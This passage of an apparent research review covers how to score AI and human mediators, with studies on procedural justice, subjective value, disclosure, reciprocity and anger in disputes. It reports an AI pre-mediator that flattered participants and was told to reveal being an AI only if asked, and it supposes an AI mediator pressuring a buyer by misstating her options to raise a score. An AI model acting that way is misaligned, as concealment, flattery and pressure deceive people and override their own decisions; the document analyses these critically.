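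To test whether a reply tends to follow a particular move, researchers compare how often it comes right after that move with how often it occurs overall. If active listening made up 5% of all thought units but 15% of those right after an offer covering several issues, it would be following such offers more often than expected by chance. Jäckel and colleagues, in *Active Listening in Integrative Negotiation* (2025), ran this kind of analysis on 48 negotiations containing 17,120 thought units. They found that active listening tended to follow offers on several issues. Negotiations with more of these pairs had higher joint gains, but neither the offers nor the listening predicted joint gains on its own. Someone who had only counted each move would have concluded that neither mattered. The result is a correlation, and people who are already close to a good deal may find it easier to listen.

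The remaining option is to have a person or an LLM judge read the conversation and rate it. In *From Moderation to Mediation* (2025), for instance, an LLM judge rates attempts to mediate online quarrels from 1 to 10 against principles written for each conversation. A rating can take account of context that a checklist misses. Della Noce and colleagues point out that a mediator's summary can open up a conversation or shut it down. They list more than thirty moves that suit their kind of mediation and more than thirty that don't. The assessor notes these moves but, rather than adding them up, rates five broader patterns, such as how well the mediator supports the parties' own decisions.

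This also makes the result depend more on the judge, and LLMs make errors both as judges and in plain coding. When Friedman and colleagues had Claude 2 apply a 19-code version of NegotiAct, it chose the intended code for 96% of specially written sentences but matched human coders on only 30% of real transcripts. The real talk was more broken and ambiguous, and the human coders had used the surrounding conversation to make sense of it. The match rose to 73% when the researchers used a simpler scheme, real transcripts as examples and Claude 3 Opus. Both models are now several generations old.

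### A blind comparison of GPT-4o and people

*Robots in the Middle* was an early attempt to score an AI mediator on its moves alone. Tan and colleagues wrote 50 disputes about undelivered parcels, barking dogs, land and the like. Some were angry, some confused and some deadlocked. Each had four messages, two from each party, and stopped when it was the mediator's turn to write.

A person and GPT-4o (the version from May 2024, since replaced) each chose one to three kinds of intervention from a list of 13 in a Canadian Department of Justice guide. The options included encouraging the parties to exchange information, suggesting a break and holding a caucus, which is a private meeting with one side. Each then wrote a message to the parties. GPT-4o had to base its message on the person's choices, so that the comparison of wording would not depend on who had chosen better interventions. Evaluators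 compared the choices and the messages without knowing which were the model's.

| What the evaluators compared | GPT-4o better | About the same | Person better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of intervention | 22 | 9 | 19 |
| Wording of the message | 30 | 12 | 8 |

Tan and colleagues report that GPT-4o's choices were at least as good as the person's in 62% of the disputes, and the person's were at least as good as GPT-4o's in 56%, which is close to a tie. GPT-4o had a much clearer lead on wording. Its messages were at least as good as the person's in 84% of disputes and better in 60%. The evaluators often found its messages smoother, and the people misunderstood the dispute more often than the model did.

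However, the people were a weak standard of comparison because they were the researchers themselves, none of whom had trained as a mediator or spoke English as a first language. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that grammar mistakes may have influenced the evaluators more than they would influence people in a real dispute.

A bigger limitation is that the 50 disputes had no live parties who could take up a suggestion, resent it or walk away, so the study could not show any effect on settlement. GPT-4o also never had to decide when to intervene. The study does show that a 2024 model could write a message that untrained readers preferred, which is useful to know, though writing messages is a small part of a mediator's job.

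### Whose idea of good mediation?

The evaluators in that study gave lower marks to people who proposed very specific solutions or said who was at fault, because a mediator perhaps shouldn't do either. But some mediators believe offering solutions and opinions is their job.

Riskin (1996), in *Understanding Mediators' Orientations, Strategies, and Techniques*, proposed a well-known grid for classifying mediators, and one side of it runs from facilitative to evaluative. A facilitative mediator structures the discussion, asks open questions and leaves the solutions to the parties. An evaluative mediator gives opinions on the strength of each side's case and may suggest terms. A third school, transformative mediation, tries to help the parties think clearly for themselves and understand each other. Its practitioners judge success by changes in how the two people deal with each other in the room,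 and an agreement is optional. (*ProMediate* (2025) supplies an AI mediator with short descriptions of these approaches, along with a problem-solving one.)

A serious objection to process scores is that a list of good moves already assumes a theory of what makes mediation work, so a high score may mean only that the mediator belongs to the same school as the person who wrote the list. The Canadian list includes caucuses and shifting attention from the past to the future. Della Noce and colleagues count both as mistakes when these moves cut short the parties' argument, which a transformative mediator wants to hear. They would also mark down the mediator in the invented exchange for pushing towards a settlement in unit 12, where Hale and Gratch would give credit for a trade-off. GPT-5's packages of terms, which Hale and Gratch link to evaluative mediation, look rather like the specific solutions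 that lost people marks in *Robots in the Middle*.

Mediators had this argument long before AI. According to Della Noce and colleagues, Christopher Honeyman watched five mediators at work in the mid-1980s and concluded that they all relied on investigation, empathy, persuasion, invention and distraction. Later projects built standard rating scales on his findings. But all five mediated labour disputes within the same organisation, and Honeyman called them "deal-makers". He may have mistaken the habits of one kind of mediator for the core of the profession.

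Della Noce and colleagues reply that each school of mediation should have its own scale. Separate scales are fair to the mediators, and an evaluator can use them to check whether an AI set up to be facilitative really is. But they don't help a court decide whether it wants a facilitative mediator.

A scorer could also judge how well each move fits the case. Kugler and Coleman (2024), in *One style does not fit all*, cite earlier research suggesting that mediators who adapt to the situation get better outcomes, and *SoCRATES* (2026) describes strong AI mediators as adapting too. The scorer could credit a caucus when one party seems afraid to speak in front of the other, and withhold credit when the two are talking well. This is probably closer to how a good mediator thinks, but the scorer has to know what each situation required, and may rely on a favourite theory to decide.

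The best reply is to record what a mediator did with a neutral code, such as "suggesting a trade-off", and to use evidence to decide whether it deserves credit. People from every school can agree on what happened. Adair and Loewenstein describe a similar disagreement about offers on a single issue. Some researchers class them as value claiming, while others class them as a search for joint gains, because wary negotiators can gradually find a good deal through a series of such offers. A researcher can code the offers neutrally, without settling this disagreement first, and then check whether the conversations with more of them ended in better agreements.

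That check needs an outcome score, so this defence of process scores depends on the measure they were meant to replace. But the objection also applies to outcome scores. A transformative mediator can be content with a session that ends without agreement but leaves two neighbours able to talk to each other. An evaluator who counts settlements would record that session as a failure.

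## The case for scoring how the parties were treated

Neighbours who can talk to each other again have gained something that wouldn't appear in any agreement. Many people who study disputes think how a mediator or opponent treats the parties matters whether or not it improves the terms. If they are right, an AI that bullies someone into a good deal has still wronged her, and a score for treatment can be worth having even if it doesn't help predict anything about the deal.

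The case for scoring how the parties were treated is stronger than the case for counting trade-off suggestions, which nobody wants for their own sake. Most people in a dispute want to be heard, and they would resent a mediator who didn't listen to them, even if the settlement was decent.

### What people mean by a fair process

Procedural justice is the fairness of how people reach a decision or agreement, as distinct from the fairness of its terms. *Just Negotiation* (Hollander-Blumoff, 2010) traces the psychology of procedural justice to a 1975 book by John Thibaut and Laurens Walker. In their studies, people were more satisfied with a way of resolving disputes when they thought the process was fair, whether or not the result was fair or favored them. People also wanted to keep much of the control over the process, such as choosing which evidence and arguments to present, even when somebody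 else would make the decision.

Later researchers treated this kind of control as roughly the same as voice, the chance to tell one's side of the story. Allan Lind, Tom Tyler and others added three more criteria: respectful treatment, and the neutrality and trustworthiness of whoever is in charge.

The invented mediator in the coded excerpt from the jersey dispute does rather badly by these criteria. The mediator asked the buyer to prove what the listing said but never asked the seller to prove anything. When the seller complained of being called a crook, the mediator acknowledged his feelings. When the buyer said she was sick of the whole business, the mediator went straight on to the next proposal. Counting good moves would miss this unfairness, because each move was reasonable and the problem was which party received it.

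Researchers have offered three main explanations of why people care about fair treatment, with different implications for an evaluator. Thibaut and Walker thought people value a fair process because it tends to produce fair results. On that account, treatment is only a proxy for the result. Lind and Tyler argued that people read their treatment as a sign of their standing in a group, so being ignored hurts even when it doesn't affect the result. Kees van den Bos and Lind suggested that people often can't tell whether they got a good result, and use their treatment as a clue. This last explanation is the most worrying because it means a courteous process could make a poor deal look better than it is.

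The criteria also depend on the AI's role. In *Procedural Context and Culture* (Lind, Tyler and Huo, 1997), American, German and Hong Kong students described their reactions to a conflict they remembered, and American and Japanese students rated ways of resolving an imaginary one. According to Hollander-Blumoff, people cared more about neutrality and courtesy, and less about trust, when the two sides dealt with each other directly than when a third party decided. But her research with Tyler found that law students judged a negotiation's fairness by voice, courtesy and trust, and not by neutrality. She suggests this was because the students, who were playing opposing lawyers, expected each other to be partisan. An evaluator could reasonably score neutrality for an AI mediator but not for an AI that negotiates for one party.

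Turning the criteria into a checklist for transcripts is harder. Hollander-Blumoff notes that researchers don't yet know which behaviour in a negotiation makes people feel that they have a voice or are respected. Interrupting might deprive someone of a voice, and quoting legal cases might seem either neutral or aggressive. For now, an evaluator has to ask the parties how they felt they were treated, as well as read the transcript.

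### The freedom to refuse

Under the 2005 standards for American mediators, the parties are also entitled to self-determination, which means they decide whether to settle and on what terms. The mediator has a duty to respect this regardless of anyone's feelings.

The jersey dispute shows how an AI could breach this duty while raising its outcome score. The best agreement in the table of endings has both people apologising, for a total of 131.4 points. Since giving an apology loses no points, an AI mediator built to raise joint gains would have good reason to press the buyer for one. But she thinks the seller cheated her over a gift for a dying child, and apologising to him may be the one thing she won't do. If the AI repeats the proposal after each refusal, or tells her she will lose the refund when the seller has said no such thing, it may reach the 131.4-point agreement, but it will have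 taken a decision that was hers to make.

Better weights would not fully solve this. Even if the deal is good for her by every measure she would accept, she may still turn it down. The AI mediator can properly ask what she expects to happen if she walks away, and point out that she might get no money. It probably goes too far when it misstates her options or won't accept her refusal. Someone reading the transcript may be able to spot both faults, sometimes more easily than the person under pressure can, so a questionnaire about feelings isn't enough to check for them.

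Human mediators don't always live up to the ideal either. Welsh and Shestowsky recall in *Lawyers' Client-Inclusive Negotiations* that supporters of court mediation promised people self-determination and a voice. Courts now often use a form of mediation dominated by lawyers, private meetings and the mediator's opinion of the case. An AI trained to imitate it could pick up the same habits.

Litigants seem to mind when a process leaves them out. Shestowsky surveyed people with cases in three American state courts before they had used any procedure. Their favourites included mediation and negotiation between lawyers with the clients present. They found negotiation without the clients significantly less attractive, though they seemed indifferent to whether a mediator took part. A person whose AI bargains for her while she does something else is in much the same position as the absent client.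 She may gladly accept that when selling a bicycle but mind it in a quarrel with her landlord.

### The Subjective Value Inventory

The most developed tool for asking people how a negotiation felt is a questionnaire from Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006), *What do people value when they negotiate?*, which measures subjective value. To develop it, the researchers first asked 103 people, including students, members of the public and professional negotiators, to recall one business and one personal negotiation and list everything that had mattered to them, according to the 2005 working paper behind the article. Coders sorted the answers into 20 categories, including money, saving face and pleasing God. The terms of the agreement came up most often, but half the participants didn't mention them at all, and those who did rated them no more important than the other things they listed.

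Fifteen negotiation specialists from a Harvard-based network then sorted 40 cards, two examples from each category, into piles that made sense to them. A statistical analysis of the piles produced four groups. The researchers drafted 66 questions, used answers from 141 students to pick the best four for each group, and checked the resulting structure on 272 others. People answer each question on a seven-point scale.

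| Part | What two of its four questions cover |
|---|---|
| Feelings about the outcome | Satisfaction with one's own result; whether one felt one had "lost" |
| Feelings about the self | Whether one lost face; whether one acted on one's principles |
| Feelings about the process | Whether the other side listened; whether the process was fair |
| Feelings about the relationship | Whether one trusts the other side; whether there is a good basis for future dealings |

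The inventory isn't clearly a process score or an outcome score. Curhan and colleagues treat all of it as outcome, including people's feelings about the process, because those feelings also result from the negotiation. That seems right for trust and self-respect, which people take away from a negotiation as they would a refund. But the buyer's report that the seller never listened is also useful evidence of how the seller behaved, although an angry person may wrongly remember that a patient opponent didn't listen.

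The questionnaire's four parts overlap a good deal. In the larger sample, feelings about the process correlated at 0.83 with feelings about the relationship and at 0.70 with feelings about the outcome. Satisfaction with the deal also makes up a quarter of the questionnaire, so an evaluator who uses the total as a process score should be careful about claiming that good process predicts that satisfaction. Reporting the four parts separately is safer.

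The inventory also needs questions about the mediator when it is used to evaluate an AI mediator, because the existing questions about listening and trust are about the other party. The buyer could give the seller the lowest mark for listening and the mediator the highest, and only the mediator's mark would reflect what the AI did.

The researchers also had 104 business students negotiate over recycling equipment for points. The correlation between students' points and their feelings about the outcome was only 0.25, so they had a rather poor idea of how well they had done. Points had no significant correlation with the other three parts of subjective value. Weeks later, the students rated their past opponents as possible teammates for an exercise that would affect their grades. Students with higher subjective value gave their opponents higher ratings (a standardised effect of 0.42), while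 their points made almost no difference (0.05). The analysis explained only 15% of the variation in ratings.

### Whether good feelings pay later

If subjective value leads to better results later, even an evaluator who cares only about money has a reason to measure it. In *Getting Off on the Right Foot*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Kilduff (2009) followed people who had negotiated job offers. Those with higher subjective value were more satisfied with their pay and their jobs a year later and less inclined to leave. The economic value they had negotiated had no apparent effect on any of these. But all three measures are attitudes. A cheerful person might enjoy both the negotiation and the job, and the measures don't show who actually resigned.

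Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010), in *The objective value of subjective value*, looked at money and points more directly, over two rounds of negotiation. People with higher subjective value after the first round got better individual and joint results in the second, even after the researchers controlled for first-round economic results. They were also more eager to face the same opponent again, while good economic results did not predict this eagerness.

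Feeling good can also do harm. *When negotiating, pride goeth before destruction*, from MIT News, describes a later study by William Becker and Curhan of students and of shipping company employees who negotiated fuel prices with one counterpart after another. Those who felt proud after one negotiation tended to do worse in the next, against someone new. At the shipping company, the effect was gone by the next day. So the benefits may depend on which feelings people have and whether they will meet the same person again. An AI that negotiates with the same supplier every month has good reason to leave the supplier feeling respected. The jersey buyer and seller will probably never deal with each other again, so for them the extra points from their rude conversation may well be worth the resentment.

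### Fair treatment and the deal itself

Hollander-Blumoff and Tyler (2008), in *Procedural justice in negotiation*, tested whether fair treatment makes people more willing to accept an agreement. Law students played lawyers in a contract dispute. Those who felt they were treated more fairly were more enthusiastic about recommending the settlement to their client, and described the negotiation as more pleasant and collaborative. Their enthusiasm also depended on how good and how fair they thought the terms were.

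The clients were imaginary, so the students' enthusiasm is a proxy for real acceptance, and nobody could check whether an agreement held. Hollander-Blumoff does cite a study of mediation in which procedural justice predicted compliance six months later. The research was also correlational, and a student who was happy with the settlement may have remembered the other side's manners more favorably as a result.

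Two studies compared how fairly people felt treated with how much money they got. In a dispute with little room for trades, students who felt fairly treated did no better or worse than the others. In a dispute with more room for trades, pairs who reported fairer treatment divided the extra value more evenly. The 2008 abstract also links procedural justice to more opportunity for integrative bargaining (the search for joint gains). But an evaluator shouldn't count a more even split as a larger total.

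The case for scoring treatment is more complicated when lawyers negotiate, because the client who lives with the settlement does not experience the courtesy. Hollander-Blumoff worries that a lawyer who has had a civil negotiation may pass on her enthusiasm to a client who received none of that civility. The gap between negotiator and client could be wider with AI. If two models are polite to each other and their owners see only the price, it is hard to see who benefits from the politeness. Scoring treatment makes most sense when a person is the one being treated well or badly.

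### An AI that prepares people for mediation

*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, June 2026) directly measured how an AI treated participants. Bergen and Kraus built a system for pre-mediation, the private conversation in which a mediator helps one party think before the parties meet. The system ran on GPT-4o, already an old model by then. One copy of the model talked to the participant, another estimated the participant's priorities and mood, a third approved or rejected each message before it went out, and a fourth wrote a report for a human mediator.

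The model was instructed to ask questions that would help people work out their own priorities and limits, and not to suggest outcomes, which reflects some regard for self-determination. It was also instructed to introduce itself as the person's mediator and to mention being an AI only if asked. This is less consistent with trustworthiness, and it would make a rating of trust hard to interpret if anyone took the system for a person.

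Thirty-eight students imagined a quarrel with two roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty of them talked to the AI for eight to ten minutes and 18 talked to a professional human mediator. All the students answered questions on a five-point scale before and after the conversation.

| | AI before | AI after | Human before | Human after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the mediator | 2.80 | 3.47 | 3.09 | 3.73 |
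| Confidence in a good outcome for everyone | 3.27 | 4.07 | 3.18 | 3.91 |
| Confidence in negotiating | 3.53 | 3.87 | 2.91 | 3.82 |
| Readiness to stay true to one's principles | 3.60 | 4.07 | 4.09 | 4.27 |

Trust and confidence in the outcome rose by similar and statistically significant amounts in both groups. Confidence in negotiating rose significantly only with the human mediators, while readiness to stay true to one's principles rose significantly only with the AI. Neither mediator made students feel significantly readier to see the other side's point of view. Bergen and Kraus fairly describe the results as broadly comparable, but they tested only the change within each group, not the difference between the groups. With about 20 people in each group, they could easily have missed a sizeable difference.

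The AI was better than the human mediators at working out what people wanted, with a typical error of 0.61 against their 0.95. It also flattered people more. About 37% of its messages contained something affirming, compared with 19% of the human mediators', and students often remarked that it was too positive. Students rated the three issues as slightly more important after talking to the AI (up 0.20 on average) and less important after talking to a person (down 0.36). Bergen and Kraus read this as a sign that the AI had made people more entrenched.

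That reading is plausible but not certain, since someone who thinks carefully about quiet hours may find that she does need them. If it is right, the AI won people's trust while making their dispute harder to settle. A treatment score that measured only trust would not have shown the problem.

Bergen and Kraus then told the model to affirm less, question vague answers and ask what would happen if a roommate disagreed. With 22 new students, the share of affirming messages fell to about 17%. Confidence in negotiating rose significantly, from 3.68 to 4.41, but the rise in trust, from 3.00 to 3.41, was not significant. People may trust a mediator a little less when it challenges them, though the two versions had different participants and the samples are too small to be sure.

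None of the students went on to negotiate, so the study can't show whether either version led to better agreements. The paper describes testing this as a natural next step.

### Treated well and served badly

The obvious worry about scoring treatment is that people can feel fairly treated and still get a bad deal. Hollander-Blumoff cites findings that people may think a process is fairer when they have had their say, even if what they said was unlikely to affect the decision. Welsh, in *The Relationship Between Justice and Status in Dispute Resolution*, has long supported procedural justice but finds it worrisome that some people seem ready to lose as long as they can do so with dignity. A language model can provide patient, sympathetic listening at almost no cost, so a company that wanted cheap settlements might be tempted to offer a lot of it.

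Apologies are a good example. Hollander-Blumoff describes an experiment by Jennifer Robbennolt about a simulated bicycle accident. Injured parties who received an apology lowered both the sum they hoped for and the least they would accept, while lawyers acting for the injured party raised theirs. An apology can be worth something, so the injured parties weren't necessarily being foolish. The jersey buyer values one at 13 points, and half of her refund at 28.5. If a gracious apology persuades her to give up that half, she may be quite content even though she is 15.5 points worse off by her own weights.

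Hollander-Blumoff replies that fair treatment doesn't systematically "bamboozle" people into poor deals, since her study with Tyler found no connection between fair treatment and how well people did when there was little to trade. This is reassuring about ordinary courtesy but less so about courtesy used as a tactic, because the students were bargaining with their peers, not with a system designed to make them feel good while they accepted a worse deal.

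A better reply is that respect was never meant to replace decent terms. A doctor should be both polite and competent, and the fact that some polite doctors are incompetent doesn't weaken the case for politeness. An evaluator can ask the parties how the AI treated them, check the transcript for pressure, and separately calculate what the agreement is worth to each of them. The calculation is needed because people are poor judges of their own results. Adding the scores together would be a mistake, because the buyer's warm feelings about the apology could then offset her missing 15.5 points.

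## Do disclosure and reciprocity lead to better deals between people?

An evaluator who has the transcript of a negotiation but can't calculate what the deal is worth would want to know how much the conversation reveals about the deal. Researchers have studied this for decades by having people negotiate in laboratories, where it is possible to assign priorities, record the conversation and score the deal in points. Much of this work is about disclosure and reciprocity. Negotiators can reciprocate hostility as well as cooperation.

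### The risk of speaking first

Disclosure can improve a deal because neither side can see a trade-off alone. The jersey buyer knows that she cares most about the refund, but she doesn't know that the seller would give up quite a lot of money to get rid of her review. Whoever discloses first takes a risk. Kong, Dirks and Ferrin (2014) write in *Interpersonal Trust Within Negotiations* that sharing preferences can make both sides better off, but the other side may withhold its own preferences and use what it has learned.

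Suppose the buyer tells the seller that the refund matters more to her than everything else combined. A cooperative seller might reply that he mainly wants her review gone, and they could then agree on a full refund, the withdrawal of both reviews and an apology from her. A less scrupulous seller would not reveal his own priorities and would offer half the refund, on condition that she withdraws her review, accepts that his stays up and apologises.

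| What happens | Buyer | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody discloses, and they split the refund and leave the reviews up | 42.5 | 35.15 | 77.65 |
| The buyer discloses and the seller reciprocates | 73 | 45.4 | 118.4 |
| The buyer discloses and the seller exploits it | 28.5 | 80.55 | 109.05 |

Even when the seller exploits the buyer's disclosure, their joint gains are well above those from the first deal, but the buyer gets less than if she had kept quiet. She might still accept the deal, since an impasse was worth only about 23 points under the original KODIS payments.

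The unscrupulous seller was partly guessing, though. He knew from the buyer's priorities what to hold back, but he didn't know her reservation value, the least she would accept before walking away. If she had also told him that she would settle for half the money and nothing else, he could have made his offer with confidence.

Disclosing a limit therefore has a different effect from disclosing a priority. It can save two people time by showing that no deal is possible, as when a bicycle buyer will pay at most $80 and the seller needs at least $100. When a deal is possible, disclosing a limit mostly helps the other side judge how hard to push. An evaluator who counted uses of NegotiAct's code for positional information would give the same credit for an aggressive opening demand as for unwisely revealing one's bottom line.

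People can also reveal priorities without stating them by making offers that cover several issues at once. Pruitt and Lewis were among the researchers who developed this idea in the 1970s, and later work presents it as a way for people who don't trust each other to reach joint gains. The buyer could offer the seller a choice between paying half the refund while her review stays up and paying the full refund if she takes it down. If his own review stays up and nobody apologises, the first package is worth 35.15 points to him and the second 46. He picks the second, and she learns that the review matters more to him than half the refund. She prefers it too, by 57 points to 42.5. He also learns a little about her priorities from the packages she chose to offer.

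### Telling people to disclose

If people who disclose more also reach better deals, that may be because friendly or clever people do both. Thompson (1991), in *Information exchange in negotiation*, partly avoided this problem by telling people how to behave. In her first experiment, she told both members of a pair to give information about their interests, or told both to ask for it. In the second, she gave only one member such an instruction.

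Giving information and asking for it each led to more accurate judgements of the other side and higher joint gains, even when only one member of the pair did it. People who gave information did not make less profit than their opponents, so the exploitation in the jersey example was not the usual result.

This is about as close as the laboratory work gets to showing that disclosure causes better deals. But an instruction may change more than disclosure. People told to discuss their interests could take it as a hint that there is something to find, and search harder for it.

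Thompson also found that people who judged the other side more accurately did much better. Accuracy mattered much less in TERMS-Bench, probably because the models negotiate only over a single price, so even a model that understands its opponent well has nothing to trade.

Eight years later, Thompson co-authored a less reassuring paper, *The Information Dilemma* (Murnighan, Babcock and colleagues, 1999). In two experiments, one small and one large, the researchers found that revealing one's preferences was a disadvantage. Experienced negotiators beat novices by a wide margin, particularly when the issues were distributive (one side's gain was the other's loss) and the incentives were large. When a task is mainly integrative, meaning both sides can gain a lot from trades, the researchers expect information to help the parties find the best joint result.

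The two papers can be reconciled because disclosure gives the other side knowledge that it can use either to find a trade or to drive a harder bargain. Driving a harder bargain becomes more tempting as fewer trades remain and more money is at stake, and practised negotiators are better at it. So an evaluator can't give a fixed score for disclosing a priority. The same disclosure may be a sensible opening in a dispute with plenty to trade but a mistake against a professional negotiating over a single price. A confidential third party would remove much of the risk, as GPT-4.1 may have done when it interviewed each side privately in Yang and Nyarko's study.

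### What the better pairs did

Other researchers let people negotiate as they liked and then compared the pairs who did well with those who did badly. In *Tactics in Integrative Negotiations*, Weingart, Thompson and colleagues (1988) sorted what people said into nine tactics, including threats, requests for information, offers on one issue and offers on several. Pairs reached better joint results when they provided more information and showed more awareness of and concern for the other side. Pairs who made more offers did worse, whether the offers covered one issue or several.

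That last result doesn't fit well with the idea that packages are a safe way to reveal priorities. But simply counting offers is probably the wrong measure, as simple counting was in Jäckel and colleagues' study of active listening, because a pair may make many offers when it is stuck and stop once it has found a good trade.

*Tactical behavior and negotiation outcomes* (1990), a journal article by the same four researchers, reports that information sharing seemed to make agreements more efficient, while the amount shared did not affect how the two sides divided the value. About 40% of offers were part of a systematic pattern of concessions, but these concessions were unrelated to the deal's efficiency. A checklist that rewarded steady concessions would therefore not have helped an evaluator judge joint gains.

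The most successful pairs also differed from the less efficient ones in how they reciprocated integrative moves, such as sharing a priority. *Social Motives in Negotiation* describes a similar pattern in a simulated job negotiation, where pairs contained two people who cared mainly about their own results, two who also cared about the other side's, or one of each. Returning cooperation was critical, and in all three kinds of pair, those who reached high joint gains talked more about priorities and became less contentious over time.

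None of this shows that disclosure or reciprocity caused the better deals. In *Motives and Cognitions in Negotiation* (1997), cooperatively motivated pairs reached a settlement by exchanging information, while individualistic pairs shared little. The motive came first, so disclosure may partly result from wanting a good deal for both sides. Disclosure can still be good enough for predicting results, but that doesn't justify training negotiators to disclose more, because the training might change what they say without changing what they want.

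### Better for the pair, worse for the person

Kong and colleagues combined 38 samples of people who negotiated in pairs. They mainly studied trust, meaning a willingness to make oneself vulnerable because one expects good things from the other person. They also calculated how negotiators' behaviour correlated with results. Integrative behaviour included sharing preferences, looking for options that suit both sides and building a relationship. Distributive behaviour included making extreme offers, guarding or selectively sharing information and refusing to match concessions.

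| Kind of conduct | Correlation with joint gains | Correlation with one's own result |
|---|---|---|
| Integrative | +0.16 (7 samples) | −0.18 (4 samples) |
| Distributive | −0.23 (6 samples) | +0.17 (2 samples) |

The signs match the jersey example, in which the exploited buyer increased the total but reduced her own share. If they hold up, a mediator's evaluator should reward the same behaviour that a negotiator's evaluator should penalise.

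The correlations are small, however. Suppose an evaluator reads two transcripts and predicts that the pair with more integrative behaviour reached the higher joint gains. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.16 means the prediction would be right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Choosing the pair with less distributive behaviour would be right about 57% of the time. A real process score would do slightly worse, because Kong and colleagues adjusted the correlations upwards to correct for measurement error.

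The evidence is also limited. Kong and colleagues included only studies that had measured trust, and the +0.17 figure comes from two samples with a combined size of 139. Their category of integrative behaviour mixes disclosure with friendliness, so a score that counted only the disclosure of priorities might predict joint gains better.

It isn't clear that disclosing information makes negotiators do worse for themselves. The negative correlation could arise because people in a weak position share more and also get less. Thompson chose who would disclose, which rules out that explanation, and her disclosers did no worse. But the experiments by Murnighan and colleagues found that disclosing hurt the discloser. The harm most likely depends on the opponent and on how much there is to trade, which an average across many studies doesn't show.

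Trust correlated at 0.26 with joint gains, 0.10 with the trusting person's own result and 0.48 with satisfaction. It predicted joint gains better when researchers measured it for the pair (0.37, from four samples) than for one individual (0.20). This is some support for reciprocity, since one person's trust helps less if the other doesn't share it.

The correlation between satisfaction and joint gains was only 0.06, so someone evaluating a mediator would learn almost nothing about a deal's combined value to the two people by asking how pleased they were with it.

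Distributive behaviour also includes dishonesty. Kong and colleagues put ethical and unethical tactics in one category because both come from competitive motives and tend to occur together, so their figures don't show how much lying helps the liar on its own. In the jersey dispute, a lie could help the buyer. Suppose the two sides are close to a deal in which she gets a full refund, withdraws her review and apologises, while the seller keeps his review up. That deal is worth 57 points to her and 61.1 to him. Apologising loses her no points, but she pretends she would hate it and says she will do it only if he takes his review down too. If he believes her, she gets 73 points and he gets 45.4.

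The lie moves about 16 points from him to her and leaves the total almost unchanged (118.1 before, 118.4 after), so it would barely affect a score for joint gains. A process score could even reward her for lying, because someone coding the transcript would probably record her false claim as disclosure of a priority.

### Kind but firm

*Influence of social motives on integrative negotiation* (De Dreu, Weingart and Kwon, 2000) is a meta-analysis of 28 studies that tested two theories about whether people who care about each other's results find the best joint deal. Under Morton Deutsch's theory of cooperation and competition, a pair mainly needs a cooperative motive. Under Dean Pruitt and Jeffrey Rubin's dual concern theory, people also need to resist giving ground on what matters to them.

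The results favoured dual concern theory. Prosocial negotiators, who cared about both sides, were less contentious than selfish ones, solved more problems and reached higher joint gains. These differences appeared only when the negotiators' resistance to yielding was high, or when the researchers could not tell how high it was.

The invented polite conversation about the jersey shows why that could happen. Neither person was firm, so they split the refund before looking for a trade. A firmer buyer would have turned down half the money, and both people would have had to look for something else to trade.

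Experimenters have produced a similar effect by changing only the setting of a simulated job negotiation between strangers. Pairs who read that their company was egalitarian reached less efficient deals than pairs who read that it was hierarchical, but formed better relationships. That trade-off may be worthwhile for two people who will work together for years, but an evaluator who scored only warmth would miss the less efficient deal.

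The size of the effects in the meta-analysis also depended partly on how the original researchers had treated pairs who failed to agree, so the way researchers score an impasse can change the apparent link between conduct and results.

### Hostility comes back too

Most of these studies are about deal-making. Disputants often start out angry, and they reciprocate anger too. *The Strategic Use of Interests, Rights, and Power To Resolve Disputes* (Lytle, Brett and Shapiro, 1999) distinguishes three things that disputants can talk about. The jersey buyer talks about interests when she explains that she needs the money for another jersey while her nephew is still alive, about rights when she insists that the listing promised a Bryant jersey, and about power when she threatens to report the seller.

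People tend to reply in kind. In simulated negotiations that the three researchers had published the year before, pairs reached more one-sided deals when a larger share of their messages answered claims of right or threats with more of the same. The researchers also tested three strategies for breaking such a spiral, and found that a person can stop one by choosing a different kind of reply.

A one-sided deal can still have a large total. If the seller gives a full refund and gets nothing in return, the total is 86.7 points, more than the polite pair scored. But the seller gets only 15.7 of those points, and a mediator should be unhappy with that split whatever the total. In scoring, the reply to a threat deserves more attention than the threat itself, because a disputant who replies with a proposal has done something useful.

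The best evidence from real disputes comes from eBay. *The Positive and Negative Effects of Anger on Dispute Resolution* (Friedman, Anderson and colleagues, 2004) studied cases from SquareTrade, a company that mediated disputes between eBay buyers and sellers online. Either party could file a complaint and ask for a mediator for $15. The researchers began with 681 cases and removed those that weren't really disputes, got no reply from the other party or had an unclear ending. Of the remaining 355, 42% settled.

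These disputes were similar to the one over the jersey. Each side could post feedback about the other, and eBay would change a bad rating only if a SquareTrade mediator confirmed that both sides had agreed to the change. One respondent offered a full refund in return for the removal of bad feedback, the same trade that helps the jersey buyer and seller.

Friedman and colleagues looked at the first message from each side, before the mediator joined. Software calculated the percentage of words that expressed anger, such as "hate". Two people judged whether each writer showed any willingness to resolve the dispute, for instance by suggesting terms. In their first message, 4% of the people who filed complaints showed such willingness, compared with 15% of the people who answered them.

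Respondents tended to return the filer's anger (a correlation of 0.49) and, less reliably, the filer's willingness to resolve the dispute (0.16). This is in line with earlier research in which people returned hostility more consistently than cooperation.

The link with settlement was much weaker. Settlement had a correlation of −0.11 with the filer's anger and 0.12 with the filer's willingness to resolve the dispute. The correlation with anger was low partly because most messages contained hardly any angry words. In a model that controlled for the respondent's reputation, each extra angry word per hundred in the filer's message was associated with about 41% lower odds of settling. Much of the harm seemed to come through the respondent's reply, because the filer's anger didn't improve the prediction once the researchers included the respondent's anger.

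The evidence is correlational because the researchers could not assign anger to people. They checked whether the amount of money at stake, the respondent's reputation or a quarrel over feedback could explain why both sides were angry at once, and none did. But they had no measure of how badly one side had treated the other. A seller who knowingly sends a fake will probably receive an angrier message than one who makes an honest mistake, and may also be less willing to settle. On the other hand, dropping the cases without a reply could have hidden some of the damage, if angry messages put people off replying.

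When the respondent already had an unusually bad reputation, the filer's anger made no significant difference to settlement. Friedman and colleagues had predicted that such people would be more conciliatory because they had more to lose from another bad rating. They acknowledge that people with bad reputations may instead know they are partly to blame. Either way, an evaluator who marked down every angry message would sometimes penalise conduct that didn't reduce the chance of a settlement.

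The eBay study is encouraging for process scores because a crude word count of a single message at the start of a real dispute gave some indication of whether the two sides would settle. It did not predict what their agreement was worth.

### When conduct predicts the deal

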